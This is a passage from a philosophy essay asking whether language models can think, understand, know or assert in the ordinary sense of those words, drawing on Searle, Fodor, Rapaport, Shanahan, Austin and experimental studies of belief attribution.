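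But some thoughts probably do depend on symbols. A dog can expect its dinner, but it is hard to see how it could expect dinner on Tuesday. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Searle has no doubt that dogs have beliefs, but thinks they cannot grasp facts about days of the week, money, marriage or events before they were born. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* also takes an intermediate position, that animals have simple thoughts. These limits make dogs a less useful precedent for language models, because most of what we might want to say a model believes is about things like dates, prices and historical figures, which dogs cannot think about. Dogs show that belief does not always require knowledge of word meanings, but these more abstract beliefs might.

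### Symbols that nobody reads

Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, which also appeared in 1975, suggests why thinking with symbols might not require knowing what they mean. Fodor proposed that thinking consists of operations on symbols in the brain. These symbols combine in much the way that words do, but they do not belong to English or any other language that people speak. On this theory, the dog's belief about the cat is an internal state with a structure we could write as

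*Up*(*cat*, *oak*),

with separate parts for the cat, the oak and the relation between them. When the dog hears the cat in the other tree, it can replace *oak* with *maple* and keep the rest. Babies and dogs could have such a system without knowing a word of any spoken language.

Fodor argued that people need an inner language to learn their first spoken one. To learn the word "dog", a child has to guess what it applies to and test the guess against what she hears. She can't represent the guess in English, which she is still learning, so she must represent it in some other language. If she had to learn that inner language in the same way, she would need another language to learn it, and another to learn that one, without end. Fodor concluded that nobody learns the inner language.

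If a child understands English by connecting its words with inner symbols, how does she understand the inner symbols? If she has to interpret them, she needs further symbols to do so, and the regress starts again. Dummett had found the same problem with explaining all understanding as translation. Fodor answered that she uses the inner symbols without interpreting them, much as a computer uses machine code. Programmers usually write in a language that a compiler translates into machine code. The machine code needs no further translation, because the computer's circuits are built so that each instruction makes them perform the corresponding operation. Likewise, having the inner symbol for cats consists in the symbol's playing its part in what one perceives, infers and does, not in looking at the symbol and knowing what it stands for.

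The third premise of Searle's argument, as we stated it earlier, is that nothing thinks by means of symbols whose meanings it does not know. If Fodor is right, this is false of people. Nobody knows what the symbols in her own brain mean in the way that the man in the room knows what English words mean. If a scientist showed you a recording of the activity in your brain that stands for cats, it would look as meaningless to you as Chinese writing does to him. The man is a poor model of a thinker in this respect, because he reads his symbols and tries to make sense of them, which a thinker does not do with the symbols in her brain.

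Searle did not accept the theory. He held that nothing is a symbol unless someone treats it as one, so a brain could contain inner symbols only if someone were inside to read them. He could also repair the premise by saying that anything without states with content does not think. The new premise is much more plausible, and it applies to dogs as well as people. But as Dennett's objection showed, the story of the room supports it far less well than the old one, because the story shows only that the man doesn't know what the characters mean.

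Other critics of Fodor's theory argue that an animal with structured thoughts should be able to rearrange them. A dog that can think *Chase*(*dog*, *cat*) should also be able to think *Chase*(*cat*, *dog*), but perhaps no dog can think that a cat is chasing it. Robert Stalnaker objects that when we say what a dog believes, we are not guessing at the structure of its brain states. These are good reasons to doubt that ordinary talk about belief commits anyone to inner sentences, but the point about interpretation still holds. Stephen Stich's *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* describes beliefs and desires simply as two sorts of functional state, and it would be equally odd to require a hungry dog to know the meaning of whatever state makes it look for a bone.

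So thinking requires states with content, and having such states is different from knowing what symbols mean. For a language model, this raises two separate questions. One is whether the model knows what the words it receives and produces mean. The other is whether its internal vectors, which it doesn't read as a person reads a page, are about anything (whether they have content of their own is a further dispute with Searle). A model could think something by means of its vectors even if it didn't know what the words mean.

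### Whether "think" has two senses

So far this supports the claim that there are two kinds of state, which could be true even if "think" and "believe" are not ambiguous. We can use some of linguists' tests for ambiguity to check whether they are.

One test for whether a word has two senses is to apply a single use of it to two things. "The suitcase and the wallpaper are both light" sounds like a joke if the suitcase weighs little and the wallpaper is pale, because "light" is used in both senses at once. In "Ann and the dog both think the food is in the bowl", Ann knows what "food" and "bowl" mean, and the dog does not. If "think" had the sense that requires knowing word meanings for Ann and the functional sense for the dog, we would expect this sentence to sound like a joke too, but it sounds ordinary. So does "Ann thinks the food is in the bowl, and so does the dog".

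The test can miss closely related senses. We say that a book is heavy but well written, although "heavy" describes the physical copy and "well written" describes the text. The test also works badly when one sense includes the other. "Drink" can mean to swallow any liquid or, more narrowly, to drink alcohol, but "Ann and the dog both drink" need not sound like a joke, because the wide sense covers both of them. Similarly, anyone who thinks-M something presumably thinks-F it too, so a sentence saying that Ann and the dog both think something could be using think-F for both, even if "think" also has a separate, narrower sense.

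A better test for a narrow sense is whether people can use the word to deny something that is true in the wide sense. If someone asks whether Ann drinks, "No, only water and coffee" is a good answer. But if someone asks whether the dog thinks the food is in the bowl, and you say, "No, it doesn't know the word 'food'", you seem to have misunderstood the question. This is evidence that "think", when followed by what someone thinks, has no sense in ordinary English that requires knowing what words mean. "Does the dog think?" "No, it just reacts" is a natural exchange, probably because "think" on its own can also mean to reflect or reason. But reflecting is not the same as knowing what words mean, so this exchange isn't evidence of such a sense either.

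Our intuitions about usage are less helpful with language models. Some people will find nothing odd in "Ann and the chatbot both think the meeting is on Tuesday", and others will want quotation marks around "think". If someone says that the chatbot thinks so, "No, it's only a program" is a natural reply whether "think" has two senses or only one, whose conditions the chatbot doesn't meet. The reply therefore doesn't show that there are two senses. Readily accepting the sentence wouldn't show that the word applies literally either, since we also say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold.

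In 1977 Saul Kripke warned philosophers against finding ambiguities too readily. He called it "the lazy man's approach in philosophy" to posit one when in trouble, because a philosopher can defend almost any theory against a counterexample by claiming that a word has another sense. The warning applies to someone who answers Searle by saying that "think" has a second sense. One test Kripke suggested is to ask whether we would be surprised to find a language with separate words for the two supposed senses. English uses "bat" for both an animal and sports equipment by accident, so we expect other languages to have two words. A language with one verb for Ann's belief about the bowl and another for the dog's would be more surprising, though perhaps not astonishing.

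Kripke's other check is to imagine people whose language we stipulate has only one of the word's senses, and ask whether they would still talk as we do. Suppose that in their language "believe" just means taking something to be true. They might still hesitate to say that a politician believes in the importance of a law if he defends it in speeches but doesn't bother to vote for it, because saying so would lead listeners to expect his vote. So the same hesitation in English does not show that "believe" has a second, more demanding sense.

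### Thick and thin belief

*Belief through Thick and Thin*, by Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015), opens with a politician much like this one, named Michael. They suspect that our mixed feelings about him reflect two categories of belief. A thin belief requires only that you represent something as true and store it as information. A thick belief also involves emotion or motivation. For instance, you might be glad it is true, openly endorse it or act to promote it. Michael thinly believes that the law is important but may not thickly believe it. Every thick belief is also a thin one.

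They used the distinction to explain a puzzle about knowledge. Nearly all philosophers who study knowledge hold that you can't know something without believing it, but other people's answers to questions don't always fit this view. In a study by Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel, participants read about Kate, who has studied hard for a history exam but panics at the last question and writes down what she takes to be a guess. Her answer, that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, is correct. Of the participants asked whether Kate knew this, 87 per cent said yes, but only 37 per cent of a separate group said that she believed it.

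Dylan Murray, Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood found the same pattern with a border collie called Cassie, who barks four times when someone asks her what two and two make. In their study, 28 per cent of participants said that Cassie knows that 2 + 2 = 4 but does not believe it. These participants granted her the knowledge even though she presumably doesn't understand "plus" or "equals", which is awkward for anyone who expects people to be withholding knowledge of meaning.

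Buckwalter and colleagues ran their first experiment on another of Murray's stories. Karen's parents taught her at home that the earth is at the centre of the universe, and she still holds this view. On a university physics exam, she answers "true" to the statement that the earth revolves around the sun, and she gets full marks. They randomly divided 329 participants into three groups. One group read the original story and answered whether Karen knows that the earth revolves around the sun and whether she believes it. A second group answered the same questions after reading an extra sentence, in which Karen tells her friends that she cannot deny the evidence from her class. The third group read the original story, but instead of the belief question, they had to say whether "at least on some level" Karen thinks that the earth revolves around the sun.

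Only 11 per cent of the first group said that Karen believes it, compared with 61 per cent of the group with the extra sentence. In the group with the reworded question, 66 per cent said that she thinks so on some level. The share who credited her with knowledge but not belief was 37 per cent in the first group and 12 per cent in the third. To check that the phrase "at least on some level" had not distorted the comparison, the researchers put it in both questions for 64 new participants. Of these, 80 per cent said that she knows on some level, 81 per cent said that she thinks so on some level, and only 8 per cent said that she knows but does not think so.

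These results fit the distinction between thick and thin belief, but they don't establish that "believe" has two senses. The extra sentence gives Karen a new attitude, so people would say more often that she believes the theory even if "believe" had only one sense. The reworded question replaces "believe" with "think" and adds a phrase that invites agreement. People may more readily say "think" in this case because the two verbs differ in meaning, or because people tend to use them for different subjects. Levy argues, in a debate about religious attitudes, that such differences in wording reflect what people hold attitudes about rather than the kind of attitude they have. Buckwalter and colleagues recognise that the extra sentence alone proves little, and they base their argument on the two changes together. But the effect of each change has an ordinary explanation, which still applies when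 the changes are combined.

The distinction between thin and thick belief also doesn't match the one between the functional and meaning-requiring senses. Karen and Michael know what all the relevant words mean but lack conviction or the will to act. So someone who says that a language model has thin beliefs makes a claim about how it stores information, which may well be true. The thick beliefs it would then lack involve feeling or commitment, which Searle was not talking about. To look for a meaning-requiring sense, an experimenter would need a story in which someone's knowledge of the words changes but her behaviour stays the same. Searle's story comes close, since the answers in it are equally good in English and Chinese, but he uses it to ask about understanding more than about belief.

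*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* uses the same distinction to settle a dispute in ethics. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who believes that an act is wrong must have some motive to avoid it, and the paper traces this disagreement to an ambiguity in "belief". On this account both sides are right, which makes the ambiguity attractive but, given Kripke's warning, is also a reason to check it.

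### Degrees of belief and new terms

A word can apply to very different things without having several senses. "Bald" has one sense, but some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. If "believe" is like this, dogs and language models may be borderline cases, as Schwitzgebel's account of belief allows. The question "Does the model believe that the machine runs Linux?" might then have no yes-or-no answer, and Searle's flat "no" would be too strong. (This is different from the degree to which a person is confident. Ann may be only slightly confident that it will rain, but her belief is still a clear case of a belief.)

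However, a single scale doesn't fit these examples very well. A dog's belief about its bowl is closely connected with smell, hunger and movement, but the dog can't state it or give a reason for it. A language model can state a belief and give reasons, though it is less clear whether it has any stable goals that the belief serves. Neither is simply further along the scale. In *Choosing and refusing*, a study of whether people can choose what to believe, Turri, Rose and Buckwalter (2017) consider whether belief might be a prototype concept, which people apply according to how closely something resembles a typical example. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but nobody concludes that "bird" has two senses. On this view, the dog and the model would each resemble a typical believer in some respects and not in others.

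They also consider whether belief is a dual character concept. The usual example is "scientist", which has two criteria: what someone does for a living, and whether she cares about finding out the truth. Someone who runs experiments just to please her boss is a scientist by the first criterion, but we can also say she is not a true scientist. Someone who says that a language model believes something, "but not really", may be using "believe" in this way. Of these proposals, this one is the closest to the split between the two senses, but people would still have to count knowledge of meaning as part of really believing. They don't seem to, because few would say that the dog doesn't really think the food is in the bowl.

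A defender of the functional sense may prefer to stipulate a new term, as Chalmers did with "quasi-belief". Kripke's warning doesn't apply then, because the defender makes no claim about what "believe" already means, and no survey of English speakers can refute a stipulation. The disadvantage is that Searle can accept the new term without changing his mind. For "think" and "believe", a stronger reply to him is that the ordinary words never required knowledge of meaning. Interpretationism, which Dennett holds, supports this reply. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that it allows very simple creatures to have beliefs without being conscious or intelligent. If a theory of this kind is right, a language model that meets its conditions has beliefs in the same sense as Ann and the dog, and we need no special sense of the word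 to say so.

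## Understanding and knowing: two senses of each

A dog can think that its food is in the bowl without understanding any sentence. But understanding a sentence seems to be grasping what it means, so "understand" is a better candidate than "think" for a sense that requires knowledge of meaning. If someone asks whether Ann understands Finnish, "No, she has only learned to read it aloud" is a good answer. Yet people also say that a phone understands voice commands. "My phone understands Spanish, and so does my grandmother" sounds a little like a joke, which is some evidence that the word has two senses, although it may sound that way only because it compares a grandmother to a phone.

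### Semantic and syntactic understanding

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, also distinguishes two kinds of understanding, but he thinks one depends on the other. He rejects Searle's axiom that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. In *How to Pass a Turing Test* (2000), he starts from definitions by the philosopher Charles Morris. Syntax is the study of relations among the symbols in a set, and semantics is the study of relations between those symbols and other things, usually the things they mean.

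Let *M* be a set of symbols and *D* the set of their meanings. The relation *R* between symbols and meanings pairs members of *M* with members of *D*, so

*R* ⊆ *M* × *D*.

If we combine *M* and *D* into one set, *U* = *M* ∪ *D*, the same pairs relate members of *U* to other members of *U*. So *R* ⊆ *U* × *U*, and *R* is syntactic by Morris's definition.

This would be a mere trick if *D* contained actual trees, because neither a brain nor a computer can hold a tree. But Rapaport thinks the meanings a speaker works with are already inside her. A child learns "tree" when someone points to a tree and says the word. Light from the tree causes one pattern of activity in her brain, the sound of the word causes another, and her brain connects the two. Both patterns are nerve activity, so the connection is between members of a single set. Cassie, a computer program that Rapaport worked on with Stuart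 Shapiro, similarly stores sentences and pictures in one network and links them.

Rapaport says we have semantic understanding of one set of symbols when we interpret it through another set that we already understand. One textbook he cites explains English sentences by translating them into formulas of logic, then explains the formulas using a database, which in turn represents the world. Each step helps only someone who understands the next one. If we had to interpret every set through a further set, we could never finish, so we must understand some set in terms of itself. Rapaport calls this syntactic understanding, and says it consists in being familiar with the relations among the symbols and the rules for manipulating them. A chess player understands a bishop in roughly this way. She knows how it moves and what it can capture, and doesn't need to know what it stands for.

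Rapaport (2010), in *Yes, She Was!*, gives two ways to explain why "lawyer" and "attorney" are synonyms. One is that both words stand for the same kind of person. The other is that either word can replace the other in almost any sentence, which we can observe without mentioning what they stand for. Both explanations are correct, and a system that had only the second could still treat the words as synonyms.

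Rapaport does not consider syntactic understanding a weaker sense of "understand". He compares "think" with "fly". Saying that aeroplanes fly may have begun as a metaphor and later become ordinary usage. But people may also have discovered that flapping is not essential to flight, since the same physics keeps birds and planes in the air. A defender of understand-F extends "understand" in something like the first way. Rapaport treats "think" in the second way, and expects us to discover that a suitable computer really thinks.

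### Whether this only renames what the man has

The man in the Chinese room is good at manipulating Chinese characters. Calling this skill "syntactic understanding" seems only to give a new name to something nobody denied he had.

Jahren (1990), in *Can semantics be syntactic?*, raised a related objection to Rapaport's earlier Korean room argument, in which a professor in Seoul who knows no English reads Shakespeare in Korean translation. He writes about the plays in Korean, and Shakespeare scholars admire his articles in English translation. He clearly understands Shakespeare, so a person can understand what a text is about without understanding the language it was written in. Jahren replied that Rapaport's arguments seem convincing only if we already accept the foundations of strong AI. The example does give Rapaport less support than he needs, because the professor reads the plays in a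 language he understands, whereas the man in Searle's Chinese room has only the rules in a language he understands.

Rapaport's better reply is to change the room so that it receives sights, smells and textures as well as writing. He argued in 2010 that these are necessary because no one could come to understand everything about hamburgers just by reading about them. He compares this with Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy and learned her first words when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. The system in the altered room can connect the character for "tree" with an image of a tree, which the man in the original room could not do. But by changing the room, Rapaport concedes much of what Searle said about the original, which received only writing.

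Searle had already answered the proposal to add a camera by saying that the man would just receive more Chinese characters. Rapaport finds this a strange picture of machine vision, because a machine that sees a car coming should swerve and needn't first print a sentence about it. He agrees with Searle that everything in the computer is ultimately 0s and 1s, but points out that everything in the brain is ultimately neurons firing.

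The argument that interpretation must end somewhere is sound, and Fodor relied on a similar one when he said that we use the symbols in our brains without interpreting them. But it doesn't show what understanding consists in when interpretation ends. Searle could say that it ends in conscious experience, and a defender of grounding could say that it ends in seeing and handling things. To rule out these alternatives, Rapaport argues that we have no direct access to the world. If you look at a small light with one eye and then the other, you get slightly different views of it, and by crossing your eyes you can see both at once. There is only one light, so he concludes that what you see directly is internal. But two photographs taken from different places can also differ, and both are still photographs of the light. The two views could likewise be two ways of seeing one light. Even if the views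 are internal, it doesn't follow that understanding them is only a matter of how they are related to other internal things.

Rapaport also denies that the man in the room is the final judge of whether he understands Chinese. In Oz, the Munchkins tell Dorothy that she must be a witch because she wears white and has killed a witch. Dorothy disagrees, but the Munchkins are the experts on what they mean by "witch". Similarly, Rapaport says, native speakers decide what counts as understanding Chinese, and they are satisfied with the answers from the room. But native speakers can know what it takes to understand Chinese and still be wrong about whether someone does, if they cannot see how he produces his answers. Rapaport admits in a footnote that the Wizard may have fooled the Munchkins too.

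In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) says that language models work syntactically and that it is "not at all clear" that they understand language. This caution is consistent with his theory, because in 2000 he listed many abilities that a system would need to understand language, including revising beliefs, making plans, remembering what it used to believe and keeping track of what the other speaker knows. Chen, Grimm and colleagues are less cautious in *Machine understanding*, and say that the models appear to have some understanding of language.

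### Meaning without conscious access

According to the physicist Roger Penrose, "understanding" in ordinary English requires some awareness. In *Understanding without Consciousness* (February 2026), Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argued that this confuses sensitivity to the structure of meaning with conscious access, the experience of a meaning. A system shows the sensitivity in how it responds to what words and sentences mean in different contexts. They think that language models have this sensitivity without conscious access, and that it is enough for genuine understanding.

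They distinguish symbols, information and meaning. Symbols are physical marks or signals. Information, in Claude Shannon's sense, depends only on how probable the symbols are. A symbol with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a page of random letters can carry more information than a page of poetry. Meaning connects concepts to one another and to possible actions, and it changes with context. They use the mathematics of quantum theory to model these changes, but someone can accept their distinction between structure and awareness without accepting this model.

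They mainly argue that meaning can exist when nobody is conscious of it. Once mathematicians had defined a group, facts about groups followed that nobody had yet thought of. A group is a set with an operation ∗ that satisfies certain rules, one of which is that it contains an identity, an element that leaves every other element unchanged. If *e* and *f* are both identities, then *e* ∗ *f* = *f* because *e* is an identity, and *e* ∗ *f* = *e* because *f* is one, so *e* = *f*. The definition therefore implied that a group can have only one identity even before anyone proved it.

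The example shows that there can be facts about groups that nobody is aware of, but not that anyone can understand those facts without being aware of them. A closed textbook also contains the proof without understanding it. To conclude that a system understands, we need evidence that it uses the structure of meaning. For language models, the experiments in which researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" are better evidence of this than any general argument about where meaning exists.

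Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi also agree with Searle about his own room. They say its rulebook is too primitive to model the structure of a language, so the room only simulates understanding. This concession is surprising, because Searle never said the book was primitive. It produces answers that a native speaker can't distinguish from her own, and a primitive book probably couldn't do that. If the man worked through the arithmetic of a language model by hand, they would presumably have to say that the system he was part of did understand.

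This distinction also differs from the one between understand-M and understand-F. A system that understands-F a sentence may or may not have access to its meaning. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi claim that language models operate with meanings without being conscious of them. If so, the models may come close to understanding-M, at least on accounts of knowledge of meaning that don't require consciousness, and we would have less need for a second sense of "understand".

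### A sentence the pupil cannot read

People can know a sentence in several ways. Suppose Ella speaks only English, and a teacher she has good reason to trust tells her that "Valas on nisäkäs" is a true sentence of Finnish. She learns to say it whenever he asks "Mikä valas on?" The question means "What is a whale?" and the answer means that whales are mammals, but nobody has told Ella this. She thinks that whales are fish. There are three things she might know:

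1. "Valas on nisäkäs" is true.
2. "Valas on nisäkäs" says that whales are mammals.
3. Whales are mammals.

Ella knows the first but not the second or third. The third follows from the other two, so a translation would let her learn something about whales from a sentence she has been repeating for weeks. Without it, she knows something only about the sentence. A Finn who had never studied biology could know what the sentence means but not whether it is true.

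Ella doesn't know that whales are mammals, even in the functional sense. She produces one string of sounds in response to another, but that doesn't stop her from telling her brother that whales breathe through gills. Knowing-F that whales are mammals should affect what she says and infers about whales. So mere repetition need not count as knowledge in a functional sense.

Ella's teacher might also give her hundreds of Finnish sentences and some rules for deriving new ones from their shapes. From "Valas on nisäkäs" (the whale is a mammal) and "Jokainen nisäkäs hengittää ilmaa" (every mammal breathes air), she would derive "Valas hengittää ilmaa" (the whale breathes air). With enough sentences and rules, she could pass a written biology exam in Finnish. She would then have states that serve some of the functions of knowledge, since they support correct inferences and answers. But at an aquarium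 she would still look for the whale's gills. Whether she knows-F that whales are mammals depends on how many of the functions of knowledge we require her states to serve.

Rapaport briefly mentions a similar student, who can calculate greatest common divisors without understanding what they are. For 48 and 36, she might divide the larger number by the smaller and then divide the smaller by the remainder:

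48 = 1 × 36 + 12

36 = 3 × 12 + 0

The last remainder that isn't zero is 12, so that is her answer. The method works for any two positive whole numbers, and she could pass a test on it without realising that 12 is the largest number that divides both. The difference between her and someone who understands divisors shows up when she has to use the answer for something. For example, if you asked her for the largest squares she could cut from a 48 by 36 centimetre sheet without waste, she might not think of her method.

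Ella may differ from a language model because her Finnish isn't connected to anything she believes in English. A model that shares concepts across languages, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to, may be able to use a fact learned in one language when answering in another. If so, it has the connection that Ella lacks, although its concepts may still have no connection to actual whales.

Ella's ignorance doesn't show that "know" has a sense that requires knowledge of meaning. If someone asks whether the dog knows that its food is in the bowl, "No, it doesn't know the word 'food'" is as odd an answer as it was for "think". The dog can see the food, but Ella's only source for this fact about whales is a sentence, so she has to understand the sentence to learn the fact. A single sense of "know" covers both cases. The dog and Ella differ in how they could come to know something, and the version of premise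 3 with "by means of them" allows for that difference.

"Know" may well have more than one sense for reasons unrelated to knowing what words mean. Kripke's test gives some evidence of this, since French has *savoir* for knowing that something is so and *connaître* for knowing a person or a place.

### Lehrer's and Sosa's distinctions

The American philosopher Keith Lehrer separated possessing information from recognising that it is correct. A thermometer carries information about the temperature but does not know the temperature, and Lehrer thought a person could be in a similar position. In his 1990 example, a surgeon secretly implants a device in the head of a man called Mr Truetemp. The device measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. One day he correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees, but he has no idea why he thinks so and has never checked his thoughts against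 a thermometer. Lehrer said that Mr Truetemp has correct information but does not know the temperature, because he has no grounds for thinking the information is correct.

Some philosophers disagree and think that a reliable source is enough for knowledge. Whoever is right, Lehrer's distinction differs from the one between know-M and know-F, because someone can understand a sentence without recognising that it is correct, and vice versa. Truetemp understands "It is 104 degrees" but can't recognise that it is correct. Ella can give a good reason for thinking that "Valas on nisäkäs" is true but doesn't know what it means.

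The philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguishes animal knowledge from reflective knowledge. He compares a belief to an archer's shot, which may hit the target, may show skill, and may hit because of that skill. A skillful shot can still hit only by luck, for example if one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. For Sosa, animal knowledge is belief that is true because of the believer's competence, like a shot that hits because of skill. Reflective knowledge, which is roughly knowing that one knows, also requires the believer to have a competent view of how reliable her belief is.

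Like know-F, animal knowledge doesn't require words, so a dog can have it. But Sosa requires a belief, while a functional definition may leave open whether the system has beliefs. Reflective knowledge doesn't match know-M either. Someone who sees that a wall is blue and says so knows what "blue" means, but may never have considered how reliable her eyesight is. Conversely, Ella might think carefully about her teacher's record and conclude that she can trust him about Finnish. She would then have reflective knowledge that the sentence was true while knowing nothing about its meaning.

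Both distinctions may help describe a language model. We can ask whether a model can tell which of its answers are likely to be correct, and whether it gives correct answers because of a general competence. Answering yes to both questions would not settle whether the model knows what its words mean.

### Bob, BOT and Burundi

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, argued that we should be careful about saying that large language models know things. He imagined Alice asking her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob thinks it is Burundi. Because Bob is often wrong about such things, she asks the same question of BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model, and BOT also answers Burundi. Alice might reasonably say that both of them knew. Shanahan asked whether "know" has the same sense in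 the two cases.

Bob understands that the question comes from Alice and that his answer will affect what she believes. If he had doubts, he could look at a map, ask someone or try to work it out. BOT is a language model plus software that adds a few sample questions and answers before Alice's question, so that the most likely continuation is an answer. Shanahan allows Alice to say that BOT knew, as shorthand, but he denies that it "really" knew. An encyclopedia contains the same fact, and nobody thinks the encyclopedia knows it.

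His best-known argument is that the model inside BOT may know that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but that this is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. To show the difference, he points out that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but that it makes no sense to speak of knowing that twinkle twinkle little.

The two kinds of knowledge are different, as Ella's case also shows, but a system that has one may also have the other, and may even need it. "Little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" because of a particular rhyme. But representing that Kigali is in Rwanda and that Burundi is south of Rwanda helps a system predict the answer to "Which country would I enter if I drove south from Kigali?" Shanahan was right that a prediction about words is not a belief about countries, but he had not shown that a model makes such predictions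 without representing countries. The "France" and "China" experiment suggests that a model sometimes represents them. Rapaport makes a similar point about descriptions of what models do "at bottom" by noting that what people do at bottom is fire neurons.

Shanahan also argues that the model has no notion of truth. It completes a sentence about the first person on the Moon the same way it completes one about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, by finding likely words, although only the first is about the real world. This gives the model even less knowledge than Ella, who at least knows that her sentence is true. However, completing both sentences this way doesn't show whether the model represents the difference between fact and fiction internally. Researchers can investigate this, but they have not settled it.

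His stronger argument, about the whole system, is that nothing can have beliefs about the world unless it can change them appropriately in response to evidence from the world. BOT can't do this, so he concludes that it has no beliefs and doesn't really know anything. He wrote this in December 2022 and revised it in February 2023, when the usual example was a program that answered from its trained weights and the text of the conversation. He also discussed systems that consulted websites, models that took images and a robot that used a language model to choose its next action. He thought it made more sense to speak of beliefs in some of these cases, but still advised caution because the systems did not learn language by living among other speakers.

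Many assistants can now search the web, run programs and correct an answer when the results conflict with it. The coding model in the Linux example changes its view in response to evidence from outside the conversation, which is something like what Bob would do if he checked a map, so Shanahan's conclusion about BOT doesn't automatically apply to it. That leaves his claim that people learn to use words such as "true" and "know" in a life they share with other people, which web access does not give a model. But it is not clear why this should decide whether the model knows where Burundi is. A child who had learned geography entirely from screens would be missing a great deal, but we would still say she knew where Burundi was if she could find it on a map and plan a route there.

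Shanahan says in a footnote that he uses "really" to ask whether we still want to use a word for something once we have learned more about how it works, not to suggest that there is some deep metaphysical fact about who knows what. By that standard, we should be more willing to say that a model knows where Burundi is if researchers find one internal state behind its answers about maps, borders and routes than if they find a separate mechanism for each question.

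## Asserting something without knowing what it means

Ella recites the Finnish sentence "Valas on nisäkäs" without knowing that it is about whales. A Finn who overhears her may think she has claimed that whales are mammals. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting something as claiming that it is the case, and it is hard to see how Ella could make a claim about whales without knowing that she was talking about them.

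"Assert" therefore looks harder to weaken than "think" or "know". Dogs can think without using words, but asserting seems to be a matter of using words with their meaning. Still, Ella's sentence means that whales are mammals, although she doesn't know that it does. So a system might produce sentences that mean something without knowing what they mean. This leaves open whether it would be asserting anything.

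### Austin's layers

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished several acts involved in speaking. A speaker makes sounds. She utters them as words of a particular language, arranged by its grammar, and Austin called this the phatic act. Normally she also uses the words to say something fairly definite, and he called the whole act of saying something the locutionary act. By saying it she may assert, ask or warn, and these are illocutionary acts. We report Ella's phatic act by quoting her: "She said, 'Valas on nisäkäs.'" If we report instead that she said whales are mammals, we credit her with a locutionary act.

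In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green uses these layers to decide what language models do. He imagines uttering the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" ("The dog barks") without knowing what it means. He does know that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, so he would agree that another verb could replace the second word. Green holds that this sensitivity to grammar is enough for a phatic act. If he knew what the sentence meant, he would perform a locutionary act, and if he also committed himself to its truth, he would perform an illocutionary act. An actor speaking her lines knows what they mean but doesn't commit herself to their truth. Green says dust that settled by chance in the shape of the same letters would contain no words, because grammar played no part in how the shapes arose.

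Green concludes that language models perform at least phatic acts, since there is good evidence that they are sensitive to grammar. He also holds that words keep their usual meaning in a phatic act, because a person can say something true without knowing what she is saying. So when a model produces the word "dog", the word refers to dogs, whether or not the model knows this. He takes no position on whether models perform the other two kinds of act.

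Green was replying to Steffen Koch, who had argued that names in a model's output refer to the people they normally refer to. Koch used the theory that a name refers through a chain of speakers, each of whom intends to use it as the previous one did. He thought a model's design could replace this intention, because developers build models to use words just as the training texts do. Green doubts that models use words in just the same way. A person may call a beach ball red because she can see it, which a text-only model cannot do. Green's own argument doesn't depend on this point, and the argument applies to words like "and" and "might" as well as names.

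But following grammar establishes less than Green's conclusion may suggest. Lederman and Mahowald use the sentence "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" to show that a process can reliably produce grammatical sentences that mean nothing. Suppose a program fills grammatical patterns with random words and one day prints "The dog barks". The program follows grammar, so Green should count this as English with its usual meaning, though the sentence is almost as much a matter of luck as the writing in the dust. We can accept that result if "meaning" is only what English assigns to those words in that order, but it would be odd to add that the program had said something about a dog.

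### The bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's output has even this much meaning. They hold that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker's intentions give them one. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat in the window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they naturally take her to mean the baseball bat, and on that interpretation her sentence is true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If they are right, what she said depends on what she had in mind, even when her hearers have every reason to interpret her differently.

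Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. Most readers will take "she" to mean Maya. But if we know that Sita can see distant things only with her red glasses on, we will take it to mean Sita. To settle who wore whose glasses, we would naturally ask what the speaker meant.

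They extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous, arguing that any string of sounds could mean anything in some possible language, so a speaker has to be using the conventions of a particular one. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car if the speaker is British and footwear if she is Canadian. But a speaker's intentions can't always determine what her words mean. If she talks about her boot to Canadians and has no reason to think they will understand her, she can't make the word mean part of a car just by wanting it to.

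Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that chatbots seem to make sense because we pretend that a competent speaker wrote their output. They compare the output to a trail that an ant leaves in the sand, which happens to look like the sentence about the bat. Sita may read the trail as a sentence, but if pressed, she will agree that the ant said nothing. Through the same pretence, she has given the trail what they call ersatz meaning. We choose whichever interpretation of a chatbot's output is likely to teach us most. When a chatbot writes that a bat can fly, we take "bat" to mean the animal, because otherwise the sentence would be plainly false.

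Their first premise is plausible for ambiguous words, whether or not their argument from tokens and vectors shows that models lack suitable intentions. The appeal to ersatz meaning is less satisfactory, because it doesn't explain why pretending that a chatbot's answer is a sentence often tells us something true about bats, while pretending that the ant's trail is a sentence tells Sita nothing about the window. The pretence is the same in both cases. The difference is explained by how the chatbot's output came about, and in particular by its dependence on what people have written about bats.

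### Passing on a message

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also describe a case in which Sita doesn't know what her own words mean. She overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, but can't tell which kind of bat the speaker means. When someone later asks her what is in the window, she replies, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." They hold that her report means whatever the first speaker intended, so Sita plausibly doesn't know its literal content. They think such uses are rare.

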